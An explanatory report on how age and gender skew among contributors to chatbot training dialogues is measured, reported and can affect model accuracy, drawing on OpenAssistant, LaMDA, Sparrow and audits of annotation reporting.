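# Age and gender skew among the people who produce training dialogues, and how well the resulting models generalise

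## How people's conversations become training data

A conversational model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Developers first train the model to predict how text continues, using a very large body of text, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. Some of the fine-tuning data comes from people, who write conversations and judge which replies are good.

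In this report, a training dialogue is a conversation that developers use to train a conversational model, or a rating or ranking of replies in such a conversation. A contributor is a person who writes, labels, rates or ranks training dialogues. Contributors may differ in age and gender from the model's target population, the people it is meant to serve. Demographic skew is the difference between a group's share of the training data and its share of the target population. The effect of skew on a model depends a good deal on how developers use the dialogues to train it.

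Few projects have documented that process as fully as OpenAssistant, an open-source effort to build a chat assistant from volunteers' work. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 small tasks, producing 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 ratings of their quality.

### Demonstrations, rankings and pairs

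The simplest way to train on human dialogue is supervised fine-tuning, which uses the dialogue as a demonstration. One person writes a request, another writes the reply an assistant should give, and training makes the model more likely to produce that reply, word by word. OpenAssistant's training code masked the requests, so the model received them as input but was trained to predict only the assistant's words. The people who write requests therefore determine which situations the model is trained on, while those who write replies supply the wording, length and manner it learns to copy.

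Rankings enter by another path. Contributors put several replies to the same message in order of preference, and developers use these orderings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score. Write r(x, a) for the score of reply a to message x. For each pair in which contributors preferred a to b, training reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred reply already scores two points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and the scores have to move. A ranking of K replies gives K(K−1)/2 such pairs.

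The conversational model then writes replies to new messages, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (PPO, in OpenAssistant's case) adjusts the conversational model to produce higher-scoring replies. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It matters for skew because nobody ranks the new replies, so the reward model applies what it learned from a limited group's rankings to everything the conversational model writes during this stage.

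For OpenAssistant's 30-billion-parameter model, this stage raised a chat rating given by other language models from 979 to 1,068 but lowered a coding score from 0.20 to 0.15. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that their rankings were partly to blame for the mixed results, because their volunteers had compared replies written by people, whereas OpenAI had collected rankings of its own model's output for the earlier InstructGPT.

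Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model. It takes the same pairs and adjusts the conversational model itself:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( p(a|x) / q(a|x) ) − log( p(b|x) / q(b|x) ) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, q is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it, and β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from that copy. The formula has the same shape as the one for the reward model, but uses the change in a reply's probability from q to p in place of its score. Both methods use preference data, meaning human judgements of which reply is better or how good a reply is, so choosing DPO does not determine whose preferences are used.

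### Dialogue policies and simulated users

Before large language models, systems for narrow tasks such as booking a table often kept a running record of what the user seemed to want. A component called the dialogue policy then chose the next move, such as asking for the day, confirming the time or offering a restaurant. Developers could use reinforcement learning to find the policy by trial and error. A typical scheme might award 20 points for a completed booking and deduct one point for every turn.

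Training a dialogue system by trial and error takes many thousands of conversations, more than most developers can ask of real people. So they built simulated users, which are programs that play the user's part. One way to build one is to record real conversations, count how often people give each kind of answer to each system move, and have the program choose its answers at random with those frequencies. If 70% of the recorded callers answered "What day?" with only a day and 30% gave a day and a time, the simulated user answers in the same proportions.

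In this design, the recorded conversations are used to build a simulated user, and the system's policy is trained by interacting with it, so the recordings affect the policy only indirectly. If no recorded caller asked the system to repeat itself, a simulated user built purely from counts of the callers' behaviour will never ask either, and the policy won't be trained to handle the request. Behaviour that occurs in the target population but not in the training data is a coverage gap.

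### One conversation tree, task by task

OpenAssistant collected its dialogues as conversation trees. A tree starts from one prompt, each message can have more than one reply, and any path down from the prompt is a conversation. The platform split the work into single tasks, so different people usually write, label and rank the messages in a tree. The settings varied over time, but at publication the target was nine messages per tree, with at most two replies to any message.

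The guidelines asked for questions that reflect real-life situations and needs, and contributors would naturally draw on their own lives. One might start a conversation tree by asking for help setting up a home web server. Someone looking after a parent with dementia would have started a different tree, if that person had signed up. Writing prompts was so popular that a lottery chose which ones to continue, and when the dataset was released, 52,159 of the 66,497 trees were still single prompts in the lottery. Because the draw was random, the chosen prompts would on average reflect the same interests as the whole pool.

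Three other contributors then reviewed the prompt. They checked for spam, among other things, and the guidelines told them to consider whether an initial prompt was unlikely to start a conversation with the assistant. That is partly a judgement about what is normal to ask a machine. A question that seems odd to a reviewer who programs for a living might be ordinary for a retired newcomer. It is unknown how often, if ever, reviewers rejected prompts for this reason.

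The server question is kept, and contributors write two competing assistant replies, often after looking things up. The guidelines asked for polite, concise replies that explained jargon unless the conversation suggested that the user already knew it. Whether "port forwarding" needs explaining therefore depends on who the writer imagines is asking. Contributors earned points for their tasks, and many of the points for a reply came later, if others ranked it highly, so writers had a reason to write what fellow contributors would like. A progress bar in the software also encouraged longer messages, even though the guidelines asked for concise ones.

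More contributors labelled the replies on five-point scales for qualities such as politeness, humour and creativity. The instructions put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and told raters to set aside their personal beliefs. This limits the influence of personal taste, but raters still had to decide what counts as rude.

A different contributor can then write the follow-up question by guessing what the person with the server would ask. Several people may therefore have written the user's messages in a thread that reads like one person's conversation, and they may differ in age and gender.

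At least three people rank the competing replies, and the platform merges their rankings using a voting rule called ranked pairs. For each pair of replies, it counts how many people prefer one to the other. It then locks in the strongest preferences first and skips any that would contradict those already fixed. If two people rank A over B over C and a third ranks B over A over C, the merged order is A, B, C, because all three put C last and two of the three prefer A to B. The merged order doesn't show that the third person preferred B.

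Merging can therefore shrink a minority's influence below its share of the contributors. If a group supplies a tenth of the rankers and the platform draws three at random, the chance that at least two belong to the group is 2.8%. The group's preference would therefore win far less than a tenth of the time on questions where its taste differs from everyone else's.

The finished threads then serve as demonstrations and the merged rankings as preference data. The rankings can also be used to select demonstrations, as when Kilcher and colleagues trained one of their models only on the top-ranked threads. They report that a small number of very active users produced a significant part of the dataset. Counting contributors can therefore give a quite different picture of who taught the model than counting messages.

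### Volunteers, paid workers and logged users

Volunteers find projects through their networks. English dominated OpenAssistant because the project grew out of the English-speaking open-source machine-learning community, and Spanish came second after well-known figures in the Spanish machine-learning community publicised the project. The work was unpaid, which favours people who find it interesting and have free time. It is not very surprising that respondents to the project's own survey were mostly young men.

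Smaller projects rely even more directly on people the researchers know. *MG-ShopDial* (2023), a set of shopping conversations, recruited 21 volunteers by word of mouth from the researchers' social and professional circles. The volunteers came from four continents, so recruiting through acquaintances can still produce variety in some respects. More recently, the 31 volunteer annotators for *DialFork* (2026), which tests models rather than training them, included colleagues from the researchers' institutions.

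Paid crowdworkers take small tasks on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The work probably attracts people who find the rate worth their time and are comfortable with piecework on a computer, and misses those who have never heard of the platform. An advantage of paying workers is that a developer can set quotas by age and gender if the platform records them. Keeping workers engaged is harder. *MG-ShopDial* started with crowdworkers but stopped using them because some left when answers came slowly and others typed very short messages or chatted about something else.

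Cost also shapes the data. For *Talking to myself* (2018), researchers at the University of Edinburgh asked each Mechanical Turk worker to write both sides of a conversation, which halved the cost and, by their comparison, made the dialogues more coherent and engaging. The collection contains 3.6 million words. But when one person writes both parts, the two speakers share the same vocabulary and assumptions, so the misunderstandings that occur between strangers of different ages are likely to be rare in such data.

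Logs of real use come from whoever uses the product, in proportion to how much they use it. They reflect real needs, which prompts invented by volunteers may not. But people who avoid chatbots leave no logs, and people who tried one and found it useless leave very few, so logs probably over-represent people whom earlier models already served well.

Consent settings further filter whose chats become training data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review of six developers' policies, found that all six train on users' chats by default and that some offer no way to opt out. Anthropic, which makes Claude, used to train on chats only if users switched the setting on. According to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, since 25 September 2025 it may use chats unless users switch the setting off. Opt-out data should represent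 users more closely than opt-in data, which comes only from people who went looking for the setting, but it still excludes those who object and know how to opt out.

### What current models still take from people

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. These summaries show which kinds of human data the large laboratories use.

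OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use all the kinds of data described so far. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, unless users opt out, as well as data that vendors and experienced professionals create. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, mentions preference data for reinforcement learning, chats that users allow it to use or report through feedback buttons, and possibly data from employees' use of internal models. For the Gemini 3 Pro family, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names chats with the Gemini apps, human-preference data and datasets directly from its workforce. Employees and hired professionals therefore contribute data too, and they presumably have the age and gender profile of their occupations.

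Some developers, including the makers of the open models Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3, say they don't train on user data, according to Maynard's *EU AI Act training transparency*.

All three large companies also train on synthetic data, which is text generated by models. OpenAI says in *Privacy designed with intelligence*, an undated account of its data practices, that it is using more of this data. The source models change with each generation. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) lists GPT-5, the o-series and the GPT-4 family, while the summary for GPT-6 Astra lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If people's rankings shaped the model that writes the new examples, some of their preferences may pass to its successor without anyone making a fresh judgement. Readers can't tell from the summaries how much passes on.

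None of the three companies states what share of its fine-tuning data people wrote or rated and what share models produced. OpenAssistant, by contrast, published a breakdown by source of the data for one of its 40-billion-parameter models. Of the 88,407 examples, 29,899 (about a third) came from OpenAssistant's own dialogues, and another 16,963 came from a dataset in which people wrote the requests and a language model wrote the replies.

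The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries from A+ to F. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 a D+ for usefulness and the one for Gemini 3 Pro a C. Its earlier assessment, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), criticised ambiguous wording, including on synthetic data. That criticism seems fair. It is safe to say that people's dialogues and ratings still go into current models, but these documents don't show how much they contribute.

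Anthropic states in *How do you use personal data in model training* that it detaches chats from the user's ID before using them. This protects the user, but it also removes one of the few ways to find out later how old the contributors were or how many of them were women.

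## How demographic skew is measured and reported

Measuring how skewed a set of training dialogues is requires first naming the target population. For a public chatbot, this could be the adults who live where the developer offers it, the people who already use it, or the people its answers affect. These groups can differ greatly. If a pension office gives a model to its staff, the users are all of working age, while most of the people affected are retired.

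### Comparing two sets of shares

Write S for a group's share of the training data and P for its share of the target population. The share ratio is S/P. A ratio of 1 means that the group is as common in the data as in the population, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it is half as common. (The inverse, P/S, is the post-stratification weight that would make up the difference.)

Total variation distance puts the skew across all groups into one number. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in share:

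D = ½ Σ |S − P|

The distance D between the groups' shares of the data and their shares of the population is 0 when every share matches and 1 when the data and the population have no group in common. D equals the smallest fraction of the data that a developer would have to replace with data from other groups to make the shares match, so a D of 0.2 means replacing a fifth of the data.

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reports the ages of the people who wrote conversations for the safety training of LaMDA, a Google chat model. The table compares these writers with three hypothetical populations.

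| Age | LaMDA writers | Current users | Adult residents | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 62% | 55% | 30% | 10% |
| 35–54 | 34% | 33% | 33% | 20% |
| 55 and over | 4% | 12% | 37% | 70% |
| Total variation distance | | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Share ratio, 55 and over | | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The same writers resemble the hypothetical users fairly closely but differ greatly from the people affected. A developer who chose current users as the target population could honestly report a small skew. But that choice is partly circular, because if older people find a chatbot useless and stop using it, they drop out of the target population and the training data starts to look representative.

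Both measures also depend on how finely one divides people. Merging groups can lower the distance but never raise it. The band for 55 and over, for instance, hides that 4% of LaMDA's writers were aged 55 to 64 and 0% were 65 or over. Reporting age and gender separately can hide more. If a population has equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men, and a dataset comes half from younger women and half from older men, the distance is 0 for age and 0 for gender, but 0.5 for the four combined groups. Chance can also skew small pools. A random draw of 110 people from an evenly split population would differ from an even split by about four percentage points on average.

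A project can also claim to be representative after checking only one characteristic against the population. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024), in *Finding the Subjective Truth*, had 144,292 people in 145 countries compare AI-generated images, and concluded that these people reflect the world population. They compared the participants' distribution across continents with the world's, which showed too many Africans and slightly too few Asians, but they gave no population figures for age or gender. They call the age distribution "quite even", apart from a tilt towards the young, but an even spread across age bands is not the same as the world's spread. Men and women were about equal in number, but a large portion of participants chose another answer or gave none.

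### Contributors, content and volume

Contributor skew is different from bias in the content of the dialogues, though the two are easily confused. A group of men can write conversations about women, and balancing the group does not guarantee that its conversations will be free of stereotypes. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022), crowdworkers rewrote passages to change the people in them, for example by turning a king into a woman. Such rewriting changes whom the text describes but does not correct skew among the people who wrote it.

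A model can be biased even when its pool of contributors is balanced. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chat model trained on the judgements of raters, 54% of whom were women. The researchers tested it on BBQ, a set of questions that checks whether a model falls back on social stereotypes. On the ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that one can't tell, reinforcement learning lowered accuracy from 87% to 65%, and the mistakes tended to reinforce stereotypes. A major reason was that the trained model answered "I don't know" less often. The result doesn't suggest that the raters' gender was a cause, and no one could have predicted it from a table of contributors.

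Skew can be measured by counting people or by counting messages, and the results can differ. *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a set of labelled Icelandic blog comments, had 170 annotators, of whom 49.4% were women and 47.6% men. The mean number of annotations per person was 113.7 and the median was 27.5, so the less active half of the annotators supplied at most 12% of the annotations. If that half had been mostly women, the dataset would have been heavily male despite the nearly even split among annotators.

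Women's share of the text in a dataset can be larger than their share of its writers. In *Wiki-Talkie*, Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) built a test of conversational models from discussions between Wikipedia editors, choosing discussions to bring women's comments as close to half as possible. In the French sample, women are 61 of the 311 editors of known gender (20%) but wrote 2,566 of those editors' 5,101 sentences (50%). The Italian sample had too few women to reach that balance, with 15 women writing 178 sentences and 131 men writing 1,989.

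For training, the share of messages or rankings is probably the better guide, because each one affects the model whoever it comes from. But the number of people also matters. In the French data, 61 women supply half of the sentences, so each woman's personal habits count for about four times as much as each man's. Reporting both the share of people and the share of contributions would let readers see this.

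### OpenAssistant's survey

Kilcher and colleagues write that 89.1% of OpenAssistant's annotators identify as male and that the median age is 26. These figures come from an online form that the project announced on its channel on the chat platform Discord. The form received 270 replies, equal to about 2% of the project's more than 13,500 contributors. Slightly fewer than 270 people seem to have answered the gender question, because no whole number out of 270 gives 89.1% (240 is 88.9% and 241 is 89.3%).

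Without assumptions about the people who didn't reply, the survey is compatible with almost any male share in the pool of 13,500 contributors. Of those who replied, about 240 said they were male and about 30 did not. The male share would be 1.8% if everyone else was female or non-binary, and 99.8% if everyone else was male. The survey is even less informative about age, since the 98% who didn't reply could put the median anywhere.

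Narrower conclusions require assumptions about the sample. If the 270 respondents had been chosen at random, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 85% to 93% male. But the sample was not random, as Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge. They note that the method favoured people who were on Discord and active around the time of the announcement, and they expect active contributors to be more likely to respond. Contributors also arrived in waves after YouTube videos about the project, and many of them may never have joined the channel.

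A weaker, more useful assumption is that men were k times as likely to reply to the survey as everyone else. The odds that a respondent was male are 0.891/0.109, or about 8.2 to 1, so the true odds among contributors are about 8.2/k to 1.

- If men were twice as likely to reply, 80% of contributors were male.
- If they were three times as likely, 73% were.
- An even split would require men to have been about eight times as likely to reply.

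If only half of OpenAssistant's contributors were men, men would have had to answer the survey announced on Discord at about eight times the rate of everyone else to make up 89.1% of respondents. A factor of two or three seems possible, but eight is hard to believe. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that most contributors were men, but not to treat 89.1% as a measurement of their share.

A few very active users wrote so much of the dataset that even a perfect survey of contributors wouldn't show what share of the messages each demographic group wrote. The released files give every author an anonymous ID, so anyone can count messages per person. But the files have no field for age or gender, and the survey was a separate form, so outside researchers can't work out what share of the messages women wrote or find the ones by people over 60. They could guess each person's age and gender from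 the style and topic of the messages, but that would assume the differences between groups that they want to investigate.

### What other projects published

Thoppilan and colleagues offered an optional survey to the US-based people who wrote LaMDA's safety conversations. Of 106 volunteers, 86% answered. Another 20 crowdworkers received a slightly different survey, which had no option for non-binary gender. The published figures are 60% male and 37% female. If these figures combine both groups, and all 20 crowdworkers answered but about 15 volunteers did not, the male share of all 126 people could be anywhere from 53% to 65%.

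Several volunteers came to more than one session, and the table counts them repeatedly because Google had removed identities to protect privacy. This makes the table unreliable for finding how many women took part. It also brings the table closer to a count of sessions, which may better reflect what the model learned from, but a reader can't tell how much closer.

Glaese and colleagues published fuller tables for Sparrow's raters, with seven age bands as well as income, ethnicity, sexual orientation and education. The tables describe a deliberately narrow group, because the researchers had limited the pool to native English speakers who lived in the United Kingdom and had at least an undergraduate degree. A pool of graduates can be balanced by gender and still exclude most older people, who are less likely to have a degree.

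There is a similar table for CANDOR, a collection of recorded conversations between 1,456 people, which *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) used to train chat models.

| Pool | Men | Women | Under 35 | 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA conversation writers | 60% | 37% | 62% | 4% |
| LaMDA safety raters | 53% | 46% | 45% | 15% |
| Sparrow raters | 45% | 54% | 48% | 12% |
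| CANDOR speakers | 42% | 54% | 63% | 6% |

Whether men are the majority depends on the project. Two of these four pools have more women than men, and none is close to OpenAssistant's 89.1% male. Older people are underrepresented in all four. People aged 55 and over make up well over a third of adults in both the United States and the United Kingdom, so their share ratio is roughly 0.1 among LaMDA's writers and 0.3 among Sparrow's raters. None of the tables breaks age down by gender, so they don't show how many older women took part.

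These projects got answers from most of the people they asked. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* also had an optional survey, which workers saw after finishing a task and which did not affect their pay. People who skipped the gender question did 46.1% of the 98,583 annotations, while women did 28.4% and men 24.7%. Women's actual share could be anywhere from 28% to 75%, depending on how many of the skipped answers came from women.

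Ignoring the missing answers makes women 53% of the remainder. This assumes that people who skip the question resemble those who answer it, and the published counts give some reason to doubt that. Workers who had already shown they did good work produced most of the dataset, and people who skipped the question did 60.7% of this group's annotations. Among the other workers, the figure works out to 13%. Where gender is known, women did 60% of the annotations in the first group and 45% in the second. If people who skipped the question resemble those who answered it in the same group, women's overall share becomes 55%, but nobody can check that assumption either.

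*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* includes a demographic table for the training dialogues, but not for the Mechanical Turk workers who judged the models' replies. The researchers acknowledge that they did not explicitly collect these workers' characteristics, and cite a 2018 study of Mechanical Turk as a whole, in which 51% of workers were male, 75% lived in the United States and 16% lived in India.

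Such borrowed figures describe a platform and give readers little information about the people who accept one particular task, who may be quite different. The 2018 study found that women were 55% of American workers but only 35% of Indian ones, so the gender split for this task depends on which country its workers lived in. Other estimates differ. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting who labels a dataset, reports that women make up over 60% of crowdworkers in the United States, while in most of the world crowdworkers are disproportionately male. Age figures also go out of date. A fifth of the workers in the 2018 study were born after 1990. They were under 28 when the study appeared and as old as 34 when the 2025 paper cited it, and many had presumably left the platform by then.

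### What standards and laws ask for

In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, structured descriptions to accompany language datasets. A data statement has one heading for the people whose language the dataset contains and another for the people who annotated it, and both ask for age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status. This division is helpful for training dialogues because the people who write conversations and those who rate replies may be different.

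Datasheets for datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the same year, apply to data of any kind. They include questions about whether a dataset identifies subpopulations, for example by age or gender, and each one's share of the data. Other questions cover who collected the data and how much those people earned. A developer could answer all of these for a chat dataset without giving the ages of its raters. If the dataset identifies no subpopulations, the developer can answer no to the first question.

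Both are voluntary. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences publish much of the research on language models, went further in 2022 and introduced a checklist that authors complete when they submit a paper. One item asks whether they reported the basic demographic and geographic characteristics of their annotators. Authors who answer yes have to point to the relevant section, and those who answer no have to explain why. The borrowed Mechanical Turk figures appear in answers to this question, although they don't describe the paper's own annotators.

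Two recent audits suggest that the checklist has had limited effect. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers that appeared at ACL venues between 2018 and 2025. In an initial test on 41 papers, the model was about as accurate as a human reader. Papers usually reported how they recruited annotators (90.4% of tasks) and what expertise the annotators had (86.5%). They reported language proficiency for only 24.0% of tasks and training for 18.7%, and often left out socio-demographic details. Papers on subjective matters, such as hate speech or humour, reported demographics somewhat more often than other papers did. These rates probably overstate how often papers report such details, because the researchers found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for annotation-related words.

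Kunilovskaya and colleagues also looked for a change around 2022, when the checklist was introduced. Reporting was already improving before then. It rose modestly that year and then improved more slowly than before, so the audit found no evidence of a substantial immediate effect. One explanation they offer is that the checklist formalised habits that were already spreading. They also found that papers using people to evaluate models reported less than papers using people to build datasets.

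The second audit, *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026), examined how authors filled in the checklist for 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025, one of the association's conferences. It covered 73,922 answers to 23 questions. When authors answered no, 44.9% of their explanations were poor or in bad faith, meaning they were very short or empty. In 6% of checklists, answers to general questions contradicted answers to the detailed ones beneath them. These figures cover the whole checklist, so answers to the demographic item may be better or worse. A yes means only that the authors say they reported something, so a reader still has to look up what it was.

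Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets data governance rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. It doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot unless someone builds it into such a system. Once the article applies, developers will have to use data that is "sufficiently representative" and has suitable statistical properties for the people on whom they intend to use the system. They will also have to examine the data for biases and identify gaps. In effect, they will have to name a target population, and one closer to the people affected than to current users. But the article does not explicitly require them to record the age or gender of the people who write or rate training dialogues. Developers must document how they obtained and labelled their data, but that documentation is for the authorities and need not be public.

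The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. They fill in a template with the data's main sources, including user data and synthetic data, and its approximate size and languages. They may describe other characteristics, but they need not report how old their contributors were or how many were women. A company can therefore comply with both rules without disclosing the skew among its raters.

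### The privacy objection

Researchers have good reasons not to collect these data, or at least not to release them. An age, a gender and a country may be enough to identify someone in a small pool. If LaMDA's 20 crowdworkers had included only one woman in her sixties, anyone who knew she had taken part could have used a file linking messages to demographics to find everything she wrote.

Some of what contributors write could embarrass them. Google asked some of LaMDA's writers to provoke the model into unsafe statements, and assured them that nothing they said would be attached to them personally. Sparrow's raters did similar work. Some of them commented that their messages did not reflect their beliefs, and DeepMind changed its instructions to make clear that it understood this. Attaching personal details to such conversations would be risky, and contributors who knew about it might become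 more cautious, which would make the data worse. A paid worker may also feel unable to refuse a personal question from the person who approves the payment. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want more reporting, but warn that it should not push researchers to collect sensitive data where this is unnecessary or unsafe.

A developer can measure skew without publicly linking people to their messages, by keeping that link private, adding up the messages by age band and gender, and publishing only the totals. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* did roughly this for gender, giving the number of annotations for each answer and hiding the exact count wherever it was 100 or lower. A developer can also remove names without counting people twice. For *Wiki-Talkie*, Fucci and colleagues replaced each username with a code produced by a secret key, so the same editor always has the same code and nobody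 without the key can turn it back into a name. Anyone can still search Wikipedia for the text of a comment, but unpublished chats don't have that problem. The same technique would have let Google recognise LaMDA's repeat participants. European data protection law doesn't rule out these methods. It treats age and gender as ordinary personal data, which a developer needs a legal basis to use, and keeps its strictest limits for categories such as health and ethnicity.

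These replies answer most of the objection, but the safeguards have drawbacks. Optional questions protect contributors, but the missing answers make the figures hard to interpret. Hiding small counts to protect people in small groups also removes those groups from the table, and in a pool like LaMDA's, where 4% of the writers were 55 or over, it would hide the older contributors first.

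## Why skew can make a model less accurate for some groups

Developers often test a model on dialogues set aside from the collection they trained it on. If that collection is skewed, the test has the same skew, and the average score can be better than it would be on dialogues from the target population.

### The average error of a finished model

Write q for a group's share of the data and p for its share of the target population (the S and P of the share ratio). Write R for the group error, which is the model's average error on dialogues with members of that group. As Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) note in *Representation Matters*, the error for a whole population is the average of its group errors, weighted by each group's share. This gives Σ pR for the target population and Σ qR for data like the training set. Subtracting one from the other gives

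population error − error on data like the training set = Σ (p − q) R

Suppose a model gets 10% of younger people's questions wrong and 20% of older people's, and younger people supply 90% of the dialogues. A test on dialogues with the same age mix gives an error of 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%. In a population with equal numbers of younger and older people, the error is 15%, which is 4 percentage points higher. The formula gives the same difference, (0.5 − 0.9) × 10 + (0.5 − 0.1) × 20 = 4.

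With two groups, the difference is the gap in shares times the gap in errors, here 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. With more groups, it is at most the total variation distance D times the gap between the highest and lowest group errors. A heavily skewed dataset can therefore give an accurate average error if the model works about equally well for every group.

The calculation assumes that the older people in the data resemble older people in general. But older volunteers for a chatbot project are probably more used to computers than most people their age, so if the error rate is 20% among them, it could be higher among older people in general.

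An accurate average can also hide large errors that cancel out. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an invented example of two equally sized groups, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts that half of all people choose A, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

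So far, the model has been fixed, so its error for each group stays the same whatever the population. The four points in the example are a mistake in measurement and don't show that skew made the model worse. But skew also affects the model itself, because different training data would have produced different group errors.

### How skew changes the model

Rolf and colleagues approximate a group's error as

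R ≈ a / n_g^c + b / n^d + e

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group, n is the total number of examples, and e is the error that remains however much data there is. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from experiments. The term with n_g covers what a model can learn only from the group itself. A chatbot might learn grammar from anyone's dialogues but learn how older patients describe pain only from older patients.

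Each extra example helps less than the one before. If c is 0.5, going from 100 examples to 400 halves the group's own term, and halving it again takes 1,600. So matching the population isn't the best way to divide up a dataset. If two groups have the same constants and one is 10% of the population, the formula gives the lowest overall error when that group supplies about 19% of the data.

Rolf and colleagues trained models on different mixes of groups from five datasets, none of them dialogues. When a model was trained to recognise malignant skin lesions, its overall error rose sharply once less than 20% of the images came from patients aged 55 and over. In the middle range of mixes, overall error hardly changed, although the error for each group could still vary considerably. Their estimates suggest that images of older patients made the model more accurate for younger patients, but that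 images of younger patients helped little with older ones. When the task was to predict income from census data, the mix of men and women had less effect on overall error.

### Input shift, judgement shift and coverage gaps

Input shift is a difference between groups in what they say or ask. Younger people might mostly ask a chatbot to fix code while older people ask whether two medicines are safe together, even if both groups agree on what a good answer is. A model trained on few medicine questions will probably answer them worse.

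There is some evidence of input shift by age. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that younger users concentrated on education and programming, while finance, content creation and religion were more common among older users. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), covering the same countries, the share of symptom questions was 14.9% among Brazilians aged 18 to 25 and 21.6% among those aged 36 and over. The increase with age was smaller in India, where only 36 users were in the older group.

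The evidence on gender is more mixed. According to Quartz, OpenAI's study of its own users found that people with typically female first names were more likely to use ChatGPT for writing. But *How People Use ChatGPT* found no gender difference in topics that remained significant after statistical correction. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. Across all the characteristics and topics examined, 11% of the associations were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 1%. People's characteristics therefore partly predict what they ask about, but most of the associations were too weak to detect.

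Judgement shift occurs when groups differ in which reply they consider right for the same input. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their manager keeps interrupting them in meetings. One reply advises confronting the manager straight away, and another advises keeping a record and finding an ally first. Men and women may disagree about which advice is better, perhaps because they expect different consequences from a confrontation.

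A coverage gap, where the training data has no examples, can arise from how people describe their situation. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that older ChatGPT users often mention their age along with physical limits or their home situation when they ask about health. An 81-year-old might explain that she lives alone and can't manage the stairs before asking about a new tablet that makes her dizzy. If every request in the training data is a single sentence without personal circumstances, the model has no examples of replies that take them into account.

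These causes can occur together, but an example with invented numbers shows how to separate them. Suppose a model answers 5% of cooking questions and 20% of medicine questions badly. Younger people ask 80% cooking questions and 20% medicine questions, so their error rate is 8%. Older people ask 40% cooking questions and 60% medicine questions, so their error rate is 14% if they judge replies as younger people do. If they also find some medicine answers too brief, and so judge 25% of medicine answers bad, their error rate is 17%. Of the nine-point gap, six points come from input shift and three from judgement shift. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents this two-part split in general form.

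Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, add a separate part for inputs that were rare or absent in training. The split is useful because the remedies differ. Reweighting the existing dialogues may be enough when a group mostly asks more of the harder but familiar questions, whereas rare or absent questions call for new dialogues. If the missing group judges replies differently, the model may need fresh ratings from that group or more information about the user. Their method measures a change in judgement only on inputs that are common in both populations. If only older people ask about stairlifts, for example, nobody can tell from the data whether younger people would have judged the replies differently.

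### How pooling can reverse a preference

The following percentages are invented. Suppose 60% of men and 20% of women prefer reply A, the advice to confront the manager. If men supply 89% of the judgements and women 11%, A wins

0.89 × 60% + 0.11 × 20% = 55.6%

of the comparisons. If men and women each supply half, A wins only 40%, and the model learns to prefer B. Nobody has changed their mind. With these preferences, A and B tie when men supply 75% of the judgements. That is a plausible share for a real project, since it would be OpenAssistant's if men were between two and three times as likely as others to answer its survey.

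Balancing the contributors doesn't remove the disagreement. With an even split, the model learns B, which 60% of men like less. A model with no information about who is asking has to respond to both groups the same way.

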